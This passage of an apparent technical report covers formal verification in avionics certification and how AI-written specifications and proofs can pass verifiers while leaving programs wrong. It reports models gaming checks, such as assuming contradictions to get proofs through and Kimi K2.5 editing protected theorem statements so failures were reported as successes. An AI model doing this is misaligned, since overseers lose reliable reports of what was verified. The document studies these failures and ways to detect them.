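### From source code to compiled code

Airbus and Dassault proved properties of source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code. Unit tests run the compiled program, so they also check the compiler's output, which a proof about the source does not cover. If a faulty compiler turned the `or` in the gear warning into an `and`, the warning would be defective even though the proof was correct.

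DO-333 therefore adds an objective called *property preservation*, under which the team must show that what it proved about the source also holds for the executable. This goes further than the Level A analysis of instructions the compiler added. AdaCore explains that a team must also consider how object code that does trace to the source behaves, and calls the subject "an open topic".

Airbus at first analysed the object code that its compiler produced, including the effects of the compiler options. SPARK contracts can run as part of the program, which allows another method. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests running the integration tests with the contracts switched on. Each time the gear warning ran, the program would also check the warning's postcondition, which would probably fail if the `or` had been compiled incorrectly. The team then repeats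 the tests with the contracts off and compares the outputs, in case compiling the contracts affected the rest of the code.

The expected results in this method come from the requirements, as the avionics rule requires. But the tests try only some inputs, so the claim about all inputs holds only for the source code. Moy thought that no reasonable approach could show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. A year later, Brahmi and colleagues reported that Airbus was moving CompCert into operational projects. CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof that the compiled code behaves as the source does. This is a stronger guarantee than the tests give, but it is available only to teams that write in C.

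Some testing remains in any case. Brown and colleagues expected it to stay mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the executable.

### Uses since DO-333

Five years after the supplement was adopted, Moy wrote that no avionics certification project had acknowledged using it, and blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. Airbus and Dassault had begun using proofs under the earlier standard, DO-178B.

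NASA had expected applicants to need more guidance, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce some. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* apply three kinds of formal method (theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation) to a two-channel flight-guidance system. They show what evidence each method could supply for the verification objectives of DO-178C. NASA says these worked examples do not represent a complete certification effort.

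More recent work often uses formal tools alongside tests. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes drone software whose developers formally checked safety properties while coding, but still measured structural coverage. The tests covered only 62% of statements and 39% of decisions in one file, and the code they missed included support functions that a modelling tool had generated. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Rolls-Royce used a model checker to generate test cases for avionics code.

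Turning a verification result into certification evidence is another obstacle. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the model checker of that name, says that this still takes significant expert effort and that the most significant remaining gap is tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool can be relied on.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) also finds few successful examples of formal methods in safety-critical practice. It presents a verifier for Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's assistant), a language for writing programs that monitor other systems while they run. The verifier can display each statement it has proved with a plain description of what the statement shows, so a certifier can follow the argument from the requirement to the individual proof steps.

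## What goes wrong when one AI system writes the specification, the code and the proof?

At Airbus, engineers write the specification before the code. An AI system can write the specification, the code and the proof in a single session, starting from a short description or from existing code. A proof checker applies the same rules to that proof as to one written by a person, but it doesn't check where the specification came from.

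### What the proof checker guarantees

With Pre for the precondition, Post for the postcondition and, as before, f(x) for the program's output, a successful proof establishes this for every input x:

if Pre(x), then Post(x, f(x))

The required output r(x) does not appear. It has an influence only if whoever wrote the postcondition put it there.

*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) defines two more properties that a specification needs. It is *complete* if every program that gives a wrong output on some valid input violates it. It is *sound* if it covers only valid inputs and accepts the required output on each of them. A proof against a complete specification shows that the program gives the required output on every valid input, and any program that violates a sound specification has a real bug. A proof checker tests neither property, because it has no access to the required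 outputs.

The guarantee is still valuable, since a model cannot get a false step past the checker by writing fluently. But most proof languages let a user assume a statement without proving it. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models expert-written specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, so the models supplied only the code and the proof. In Dafny, one of the languages tested, Gemini-3 Flash satisfied the built-in verifier on 55.8% of the tasks, but the figure fell to 40.3% after another model checked that the code did what the task described. Some of the models' solutions assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

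A tool can search a proof for unproved assumptions. The simpler algorithms are harder to exclude, because the specification allows them and their proofs can be genuine.

### Four specifications that accept a faulty program

The table shows which programs a verifier would accept under four bad specifications and one good one. The example uses the gear warning, with valid height readings only, and the faulty version that has `or` instead of `and`.

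| Specification | Correct "and" program | Faulty "or" program | Program that never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Weak: no warning at 500 ft or more with the gear locked | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Copied: warning exactly when the height is below 500 ft or the gear is not locked | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| H1, with the added precondition that the gear is unlocked exactly when the height is below 500 ft | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
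| H1 for every valid height | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

A specification without a postcondition is *vacuous*, meaning that any program satisfies it. The verifier may still check that the program finishes and does not crash, but not what the program computes.

A specification is *weak* if some wrong programs also satisfy it. The weak rule in the table is true and traces to H1, so a reviewer who compares the two will find no error. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to notice that the rule leaves out the case in which the warning should sound.

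A specification copied from the code states what the code does. If the code is faulty, the specification rejects a correct program, much as a test that enforces the fault does. It also looks thorough because it defines the output for every input.

With the added precondition, the postcondition can match H1 word for word. The proof then covers only two situations, low with the gear up and high with the gear down, where "and" and "or" give the same answer. It leaves out cruise and every normal landing, where the faulty program sounds a false alarm.

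A reviewer would probably notice such an odd precondition, but others look reasonable. Suppose the code ignores H2, the requirement for invalid height readings. A proof of the full postcondition then fails, and a model can make it succeed by adding the precondition that `height_valid` is true. This precondition looks like ordinary care about inputs, but it excludes the only case H2 covers.

Whether anyone finds out depends on the code that calls the gear warning. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes how CrossHair, an analysis tool for Python, reports an error when a caller it is analysing passes an input that the precondition excludes. CrossHair does not report this error if the caller is outside the analysis.

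### Verified programs with no postcondition

A figure such as "99% verified" can hide all of this. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three properties that such figures tend to merge:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier accepts the proof.
- **Binding:** the proof refers to a separately defined specification.
- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user wanted.

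The *ensures-binding gate*, named after the `ensures` clauses used for postconditions in Dafny, checks binding in systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate files. For the gear warning, the specification file might define `WarningCorrect` from H1. The gate accepts the implementation only if at least one of its postconditions refers to `WarningCorrect` or something else defined in that file. It checks only the text, without proving anything, and takes less than ten milliseconds.

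Vempaty and colleagues added the gate after auditing their own system, VCG. About 27% of the verified components made no such reference, according to an internal count that still needs validation. They then applied the gate to a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. They rebuilt that system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

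| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The researchers caution that Li and colleagues never aimed at full postconditions, and that the worked example in their prompt has a method without one. The example then gives a few sample values, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model reproduced that pattern, so the fault is in using the acceptance rate as a summary, not in the system.

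A missing reference also does not prove that a specification is empty. The gate accepts a named predicate that is always true, but it rejects `r == 2 * x` for a method that doubles a number, even though that postcondition specifies the method completely. The 1.9% therefore understates how many samples had a meaningful specification. The stronger finding is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval samples had no postcondition.

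Most of these programs were correct anyway. On HumanEval, 1,519 of the 1,640 attempts passed the basic tests. But the verifier had accepted 1,625, so at least 106 accepted programs failed those tests.

### Structurally sound and still wrong

VCG divides the work among seven agents that all run on the same model, including one that writes specifications, one that writes code and one that works on the proof. It ships a component as verified only if the component passes the gate. On two sets of Rust programming problems, the researchers ran hidden tests on the samples in which every component had passed.

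| Problem set | Fully verified samples | Failed hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 | 11.5% |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 1,545 | 229 | 14.8% |

A weak specification is one possible cause of these failures. In an example from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the predicate requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the proof and the gate. Vempaty and colleagues warn that errors in translation, the test set-up or the tests could also explain some failures, and their totals do not separate these causes.

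Of the 1,316 VeriContest samples that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed a further set of checks that included the precondition and postcondition. In most cases, the code seemed right but the specification fell short of what the benchmark required, so the proof added less assurance than "verified" suggests.

### Weak clauses and convenient assumptions

The same model can write a good specification on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The 2026 study *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* compares a weak, a strong and a correct postcondition for one method in an example from Claude Opus 4.5. Dafny accepted the method body with all three, and only test cases exposed the incorrect ones.

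*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example of a small contract (a precondition and postcondition together) with a weak postcondition and an unnecessary precondition. A C function adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum. The model's postcondition says only that the function returns 0 or -1, its codes for success and failure, and does not mention the sum. The precondition requires the list to exist, although the code handles a missing list. The verification tool still reported a full proof.

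A more advanced specification tool wrote a better contract, also fully proved, for the same function. But the contract allowed a caller to store the sum in the same place as the second number. The function writes there before it has finished reading its inputs, so adding 3 and 5 gives 6. This contract needed an additional precondition, so a reviewer cannot assume that fewer preconditions are better.

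Sometimes the model changes what it was supposed to prove. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that Kimi K2.5 often edited protected parts of a file in early runs, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers then had a program restore the original text and send the model an explanation of what it had done wrong.

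### How human and model specifications fail

People also write bad specifications. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, a proof-checking language. Each problem has a reference specification written by a person. The auditors used agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications. The team that built CLEVER reviewed and accepted every finding.

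In 48 of the 80 problems, the person had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" where the meaning was "if P, then Q". Applied to the gear warning, "if the reading is valid, the warning follows H1" would become "the reading is valid and the warning follows H1". No program can satisfy the second version when the sensor fails. In another 12 problems, the person had grouped the parts of a formula incorrectly. The remaining errors concerned meaning, most often because the person had misread the description.

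Claude's specifications had almost the opposite problem. The Lean was nearly always right, and most of the errors were missing constraints. Errors were also far rarer, appearing in 10 specifications in the first run and in 2 after the researchers added guidelines and examples. A reviewer used to human mistakes that are visible on the page, such as a misplaced bracket, may therefore look for the wrong thing. Noticing a missing constraint requires comparing the specification with the requirement.

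A proof attempt does not reliably expose a flawed specification, even when the model could have recognised the flaw. In total, 81 entries were flawed, including one further problem with a faulty helper definition. Claude proved an implementation correct against 34 of them, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose error probably weakened the specification, but on 21 of the other 64. This fits the table for the gear warning, since a weaker specification is easier to satisfy.

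However, current models write good specifications for small, well-described tasks. Across its runs, Claude produced a specification that the agents judged a valid reading for 98.8% of the CLEVER problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared a different system's specifications with reference specifications for 188 problems. The two were logically equivalent in 150 cases, and in another 16 the fault was in the reference.

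### Real software projects

Bug reports in large projects leave more unspecified than programming exercises do. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. An agent counts as resolving an issue if its patch passes hidden tests.

For each issue, the researchers had an AI pipeline build a reference specification with access to the known fix, then tried to break the specification with mechanical checks and AI auditors. In one issue, a chart's axes cut off part of the drawing. The specification requires every point to lie inside the computed bounds and each side of the bounds to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, bounds far larger than the drawing would satisfy the specification.

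The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help, using three verifiers called Nagini, Velvet and Lean.

| What the agent worked from | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue alone, without a verifier | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| The issue and a specification it wrote itself | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| The issue and a correct specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

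The first row is a single run, repeated for comparison. Writing its own specification raised the agent's score by at most 0.6 points and lowered it by as much as 1.2. When the agent also had to produce a proof against that specification, it still scored only 84.0% to 85.4%. A proof was therefore not hard to get, but it did little to correct the agent's understanding of the issue.

The likely reason, as with tests, is that the same misreading can go into both the specification and the code. A correct specification adds information the agent did not have.

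Another result supports this explanation. Agents given a correct specification in structured English, without formal logic, resolved 97.8% of the issues, slightly more than with formal specifications. But only 80.0% passed when auditors also searched for inputs on which the patch and the known fix behaved differently. With formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% of the issues passed both the tests and the proof. The comparison is not exact, because searching for differences in behavior is not the same check as verifying against a specification. Still, the information in the specification seems to have been enough to pass the tests, while the proof gave assurance about inputs the tests missed.

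Part of the gain came from knowing where to look, since a specification shows which functions need to change. Agents that were told only the location resolved 88.2%. Those that knew the location and also wrote and proved their own specification resolved 89.6% to 92.0%, even under the stricter scoring. Self-written specifications may therefore help somewhat once the agent knows which code to change. Ma and colleagues conclude more broadly that such specifications do not help, but this applies to agents that have to find the relevant code themselves.

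The researchers also asked the model to write only a specification, with an implementation to show that code could satisfy it. Three AI auditors examined each specification, and 46.0% passed with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean. The most common failure was a lack of *faithfulness*, with between 37% and 52% of the specifications not covering all the functions whose behaviour the issue concerns. Preconditions that were too strict and postconditions that a buggy function could satisfy were much rarer, at no more than 5.6% with any verifier.

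For the gear warning, an unfaithful specification might describe the function that sets `warning` perfectly but omit the component that supplies `height_valid`, which in effect leaves that component without a postcondition. If the component marks failed readings as valid, the proof about the warning still holds, but the aircraft behaves wrongly. This gap is harder to see than one in a single function, because every specification that was written may be complete.

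Of the specifications that agents wrote for issues they failed to resolve, 92.3% failed this audit, against 50.5% for issues they resolved. About half of the successful patches therefore had an inadequate specification, much as with VCG. The verdicts come from language models, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they are evidence rather than proof. A team also cannot count on the 94% to 96% in practice, because the system that built the reference specifications had already seen the fix.

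### Contracts inferred from existing code

In the examples so far, the model started from a description, but much existing software has no usable one. Several systems therefore use a model to infer a contract from the code. SpecGen, for example, prompts a model to write a contract for a Java method, then sends the verifier's error messages back to the model until the verifier accepts the contract.

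*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested SpecGen and two similar approaches with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 14,936 specifications that the verifier accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the proof was about a different program. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

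In one example, a method swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The model's postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter change to any capital letter, so code that turned "b" into "Q" would pass. The model's precondition also excludes characters such as "+", even though the method handles them correctly.

Tools that contain no language model can have the same problem. Misu and colleagues also ran two older tools of this kind, Houdini and Daikon, and found that 17% of Houdini's accepted specifications and 21% of Daikon's had no postcondition. Houdini starts with many candidate statements and deletes each one that the verifier refutes. If the code is faulty, Houdini deletes correct statements about the intended behaviour that the code violates. SpecGen's loop similarly pushes a model to fit the specification to the code. A model that first wrote H1's "and" for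 the faulty gear warning would get an error message, and the quickest way to remove the error would be to write "or".

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs, but much of the research does not test this. Misu and colleagues used methods from benchmarks and treated the supplied code as correct. They also replaced informative class and method names with neutral ones so that the models would reason from the code alone, which removed clues to what the programmer meant. *SpecMind* (2026) infers postconditions from the correct version of a program and then tests them on a buggy version, where the best method caught 39.6% of the bugs. Richter and Wehrheim hid the implementation and gave the model only the function's signature, documentation and surrounding context. Their contracts could catch real bugs but were not inferred from faulty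 code.

The closest experiment is in *Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025). The researchers put small bugs into 50 C programs and asked DeepSeek-R1 to write three specifications for each. When the programs kept their original function names, the model identified the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. Yet in every reasoning trace the researchers examined, it chose to describe the code as written. For example, in a function that tests for palindromes, the model identified that the comparison started one character too far to the right but still specified the faulty behaviour.

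The instructions partly explain this. The researchers had asked the model for annotations describing the program's functional behaviour and told it not to edit the code. When they changed the prompt to say that the code might contain bugs and that the specification should describe the intended behaviour, the model's annotations came closer to doing so. The paper's introduction reports that the model almost always aimed at the intended behaviour, but the detailed account supports this only for the revised prompt.

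A year earlier, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024), in *Specify What?*, had reported that GPT-4's specifications tended to describe what a program was meant to do, even when its code had bugs. The test covered only eight faulty programs, and the model fell back on implementation details when a program's purpose was unclear. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* applies the lesson by requiring its agent to state what a function is meant to do, using names, documentation and how callers use the result.

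It is not known how often current models turn a bug into a contract and a verifier then proves the faulty code correct against it. The mechanism is clear and there are examples, but none of these studies measured its frequency. Granberry and colleagues mainly studied the model's reasoning and did not report a rate for the specifications.

A better prompt can help only if the code contains enough information to work out what the program was meant to do. Many of the 50 C programs were textbook exercises or famous algorithms, which a model can recognise even with a bug in them. In the three attempts where DeepSeek-R1 did not identify the purpose, the function names were gone and the bug had made the program resemble a different, sensible one. A landing gear warning with 1,500 typed instead of 500 is also a sensible program. Even extensive knowledge of landing gear might not reveal the error,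 because the number 500 is in H1 and nowhere in the code.

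## How can one measure whether a machine-written specification is strong enough?

A proof can succeed while leaving most of a program's behaviour unconstrained, so proofs need a counterpart to structural coverage analysis. The ensures-binding gate detects proofs that don't refer to a separate specification, but it cannot distinguish H1 from a much weaker rule about the same output. Several other checks can, and researchers have tried most of them on Dafny programs.

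### Changing the code and repeating the proof

Mutation can test a specification the same way it tests a test suite. A tool makes one small change to the code, producing a *mutant*, then reruns the verifier with the specification unchanged. If the proof fails, the specification rules out that change. If the proof still succeeds, the mutant *survives*, and the specification may be weak.

For valid height readings, changing `and` to `or` in the correct gear warning program produces a mutant that still satisfies the weak specification, which requires only that the warning be off at 500 feet or more with the gear locked. The mutant therefore survives, which shows that the specification is too weak. The same mutant violates a specification that states H1 in full.

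Large verified systems have had the same problem. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier team's change to IronFleet, a verified distributed system. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The team disabled that part of the code with a small patch, and the proof still passed.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automated the method with 40 kinds of change. It made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and on average a program's specification rejected 82% of its valid mutants. In total, 30,459 mutants survived. One person spent eight hours inspecting 284 of them, from 24 files.

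| What the surviving mutant showed | Mutants |
|---|---|
| A weak specification | 77 |
| No change in the program's behaviour | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 mutants came from five weak specifications, three of which had much the same flaw. One of these three was for a method that should return the elements common to two lists. Its postcondition required everything in the result to be in both lists but did not require the result to include every common element, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

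More than half of the inspected survivors were false alarms. For example, if heights are whole numbers, changing `height_ft < 500` to `height_ft <= 499` does not affect the gear warning, so even a perfect specification will accept the change. A score below 100% may therefore not indicate a weakness in the specification, and someone has to inspect the survivors to find out.

### One permitted output for each input

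DafnyCert removes much of this manual work by looking for evidence that a verifier can check. In the earlier proof notation, it defines a specification as *strong* if, for every input x that satisfies Pre(x), exactly one output y satisfies Post(x, y). A specification is *weak* if some permitted input has more than one such output.

To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a mutant that passes the proof and an input on which the mutant and the original give different outputs. In one example, a method should count the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. The tool replaced the method with one that returns 0, which also passes the proof. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

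To show strength, the tool writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny may use only the method's specification, not its code, so it has to show that:

if Pre(x), Post(x, y₁) and Post(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

This check fails under the weak gear specification, which allows the warning to be on or off at 400 feet, but succeeds under H1. It resembles the completeness activity in DO-333.

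Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and it settled 91.3% of them automatically. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found the evidence for nearly all the rest, at about $0.27 per method. The same validator checked the agent's evidence and the tool's, so nobody had to trust the agent.

In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. This is not a typical rate for machine-written specifications, because one of the two benchmarks deliberately asked a model for weak ones. Comparing the results with the benchmarks' own labels is more informative. In the benchmark that asked for weak specifications, 252 of the 359 single-method specifications labelled strong (70%) were weak. In the other, where people assigned the labels, about one in ten of the specifications labelled strong was weak.

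The study also shows that a mutation score is a poor guide to a specification's strength in difficult cases. Among the 324 methods for which the tool had a score but no conclusive evidence, 61 of the 72 strong specifications had at least one surviving mutant, while 21 weak ones had none. A weak specification can reject every mutant because the tool never generated one that it would have accepted.

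This definition of strength has two limits. First, it counts a faithful specification as weak if the requirement permits several outputs, as when a display must show the height to within 10 feet. Second, it covers only the inputs that the precondition permits. The earlier version of H1, with the odd precondition that the gear is unlocked exactly when the height is below 500 feet, is strong by this definition. The `or` mutant survives under it, but gives the same output as the original on every permitted input, so none of those inputs is evidence of weakness.

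### Assumptions that make anything provable

Contradictory assumptions make a specification vacuous, just as a missing postcondition does. Suppose one precondition of the gear warning limits the height to between 0 and 2,500 feet, and another, written for the wrong units, requires it to be above 3,000. No height satisfies both, so the verifier accepts any program, including one that never warns.

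Contradictions can be less obvious. In an example from the language's developers (Dafny, 2023), a search function must return a position strictly between a start and an end. When a caller passes 0 and 1, the function can't meet this specification because no whole number lies between them, and from that point on Dafny can prove false statements.

The oldest check for this is *smoke testing*, in which a tool inserts the statement "false" at various points in the program and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or the program can never reach it. DafnyCert runs this check before it accepts a specification as strong. But a failed attempt to prove "false" does not show that the assumptions are consistent, since the solver may have failed to find a contradiction that exists.

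A single clause can also be vacuous. Suppose somebody types −500 instead of 500, so the postcondition reads "if the height is below −500 feet and the gear is not locked, then the warning is on". The precondition rules out negative heights, so the "if" part is never true and the clause holds for every program. A tool can detect this by changing the "then" part, for example from "on" to "off", and checking that the proof still succeeds.

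Repeating the proof for every alteration is slow. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how to get similar information from the original proof. To prove a statement, Dafny asks a solver for a case in which the statement is false. If the solver proves that no such case exists, it can also list the facts it used. If the statement to be proved is not on the list, the solver didn't need it, and the proof is vacuous.

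Tomb and Joshi, both at Amazon, ran this analysis on four Dafny code bases, including Amazon's encryption software, and got about 700 warnings. Roughly three-quarters concerned assumptions or intermediate steps that the proofs did not need, which is usually harmless. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the background rules that Dafny adds to every proof. This contradiction was the most serious specification mistake in the study, and nobody would have found it by reading the programs. Dafny's developers have since fixed it. On the one code base where the researchers could compare the methods, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings and the analysis produced 78.

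Turning the analysis on increased the average proof time by 20% to 73%, but the median hardly changed because a few very hard proofs caused most of the delay.

### The parts of the program that a proof needs

The solver's list of facts also includes the program statements that the proof used. Any other statement could change arbitrarily without making the proof fail. Dafny can print these other statements under the heading "Unused by proof", and this report is the closest counterpart to a structural coverage report. For a binary search with no postcondition, Dafny proves only that the program never reads outside the list being searched. The report then shows every statement that returns an answer as unused, so a developer can see that the proof did not check the answers.

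Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, developed a version for systems that run in repeated steps, as flight software does. An *inductive validity core* is a subset of the system's parts that is enough to prove the property. It is *minimal* if no smaller subset of it is enough. The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove the parts one at a time, retry the proof, and put back any part whose removal makes the proof fail. Their faster algorithm starts from the solver's own list.

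Their example is a program that mixes its input with its previous output, takes the absolute value, and adds the result to a running total. The total can never be negative, however the mixing works, so the mixing step is not in the minimal core. An ordinary dependency analysis would keep that step because it affects the total. Hardware engineers make the same distinction. *LASA* (2025) describes one measure for a property's *cone of influence*, which is all the logic that could influence the property, and another for the *proof core*, which is the part that the proof needs.

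This kind of coverage can be complete even when a specification is weak. The gear warning is a single assignment, and the proof of the weak specification depends on it, because an arbitrary replacement might turn the warning on at 2,000 feet with the gear locked. The report would therefore show 100%. A finer analysis could treat the assignment's two conditions separately. At 500 feet or more with the gear locked, both conditions are false, and either one is enough to keep the warning off. The analysis would therefore list one condition as unused, which would expose the weakness. It could list either one, because the proof has two minimal cores.

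*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) measured how well such coverage agrees with human judgement. Its tool also separates statements that support the postcondition from those that support only side checks, such as staying within the bounds of a list. On AI-written Dafny programs that people had labelled, the tool recognised strong postconditions with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1.00. But it flagged only 13 of the 34 weak postconditions. One that it missed belonged to a method for the volume of a cylinder, where the proof used every line even though the postcondition was weak.

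All 13 flags were correct, but on the larger DafnyCert dataset the tool missed 393 of the 3,323 weak specifications and wrongly flagged 167 of the 587 strong ones. A known defect may explain some of the false alarms: the tool always reports statements containing "for all" as unused, even when the proof needs them. The tool can also miss weak specifications because a solver's list may include facts that the proof doesn't need.

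Developers can also use proof coverage as a target. *MicroAssert* (2026) generates properties for processor designs, measures which statements the proofs needed, and uses the statements they didn't need to guide the next round, until coverage stops rising. Properties generated this way carry the same risk as tests copied from the code to fill a coverage gap.

Ghassabani and colleagues also suggest generating traceability links from the proofs instead of making them by hand. A proof core would show accurately which code a property depends on. But if the specification was copied from the code, the link would connect the code to a property taken from that same code.

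*Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof*, by Le, Correnson and colleagues, starts from the position of an avionics engineer at Level A, who verifies each function by unit tests or unit proof and has to show enough coverage of both the code and the specification. According to Tomb and Joshi, Le and colleagues count code as covered to the extent that mutating it makes a proof or a test fail. This measures tests and proofs on one scale, which the subgroup behind DO-333 did not think practical.

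### Running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

One can also test a postcondition directly. A tool turns it into a program that takes an input and a proposed output and checks whether they satisfy the postcondition. The program should accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,006 Rust programming problems with a tool called Post2Exe, which could convert 85% of the postconditions. People checked the rest, such as those that make a claim about infinitely many values. The wrong outputs came from running faulty versions of each program, some written by a language model and some made by mutation, and from altering correct outputs directly. A typical problem had about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

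The tests found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output, although experts had already reviewed the specifications. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the answer −9 and −8. A reader can easily miss that no rule excludes other negative numbers, but a program that tries thousands of wrong answers is likely to find the gap.

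The right outputs came from running each problem's verified program, which had first passed the hidden tests of LeetCode or Codeforces, websites that judge solutions to programming problems. Someone outside the project had therefore checked each program against its problem, which makes the method defensible even though it resembles taking expected results from the code.

A translated postcondition may differ from the original. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) address this in Lean by keeping two forms of each postcondition, one that defines a correct output and one that a computer can run, and proving that they agree on every valid input. They produced 3,037 problems this way. They fixed the test cases before a model wrote any specification, and took the correct outputs from separate reference solutions. Later steps could not change a specification that had passed, so the model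 could not weaken it to make something else succeed.

Attempts to prove that the two forms of the postcondition agree exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed all the tests and a review by AI judges. In 19 of them, the mistake was in the form that the tests never run. Experts then checked 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21, and proofs that the solutions were correct revealed one more. In nine of the 300, both forms contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so they agreed with each other and no proof of agreement could have revealed the error.

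Wang and colleagues also used the tests as a reward for training. On their own benchmark, the share of problems for which an open model wrote an acceptable specification within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%. "Acceptable" means that the specification passed the tests and the AI judges, so the gain may include faulty specifications that both missed. When the researchers used proofs to check the trained models' accepted specifications, the two forms agreed in 99.2% of cases, but two forms can agree and both be wrong, as the nine shared errors show.

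### Translating a specification back into plain language

A model that sees only the formal specification can describe it in ordinary language, and a person or another model can compare the description with the original request. For the copied gear specification, the model should write something like "the warning is on when the aircraft is below 500 feet or the gear is not locked". Anyone who compares this with H1 can see that "or" should be "and".

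The weak specification is as hard to catch in plain language as in logic, because its description would be true. The method also depends on hiding the request from the model that writes the description. If the model saw the request, it might describe what the specification was supposed to mean rather than what it says.

The evidence for this check is thinner than for the others. Clover, a 2024 system that Silva and colleagues mention, uses language models and a verifier to check that code, specifications and plain descriptions are consistent. AUXSPEC gives some indirect evidence. Its AI judges compared each postcondition with the problem description without first translating it back into plain language, and they passed the specifications in which the experts later found mistakes.

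### Strength and source

The table shows the results of the checks on the gear warning specifications from the last section. The mutation swaps `and` with `or`. The checks on each specification start with a program that satisfies it, so those on the copied specification start with the faulty program. The last column uses test T2, in which the aircraft is at 400 feet with the gear locked and H1 requires the warning to be off.

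| Specification | Does the proof notice the mutation? | Does the proof need the assignment? | One output per permitted input? | What the specification accepts for T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | No | No | No | On or off |
| Weak | No | Yes | No | On or off |
| Copied from the faulty code | Yes | Yes | Yes | On only |
| H1 with the odd precondition | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, as it excludes the input |
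| H1 for every valid height | Yes | Yes | Yes | Off only |

The copied specification scores the same as the full version of H1 in every column but the last. It specifies the exact output for every input, so it rejects any mutation that changes the program's behaviour, including the one that would correct the fault. Only T2 refutes it, because someone worked out T2's expected result from H1.

One such result is enough to show that a specification is wrong, but a handful of them cannot show that it is right for every input. The other checks can show that a specification leaves no output undetermined, so a team needs both kinds of evidence. The weak specification, which came from H1, leaves too much undetermined. The copied one is complete but was taken from the wrong source.

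DafnyCert contains a real example of the second failure. People had labelled one specification weak because it did not match its task, but the tool proved that it permits exactly one output for every input. Both judgments were correct. Silva and colleagues call their measure *intrinsic* because it depends only on the specification, and the human labels *extrinsic* because they depend on what somebody wanted.

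A better intrinsic measure would not close this gap. Suppose another aircraft has a reminder light that should be on whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet or the gear is not locked. The copied specification, the faulty code and the proof would all be correct for that light. The three files would be identical to those for the gear warning, so any measure computed from them would give the same result for both, even though the specification is wrong for the warning. The files also cannot show where the specification came from, because an engineer working from the light's requirement and a model reading the faulty code could write the same line.

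## What would the equivalent rule say for one AI system?

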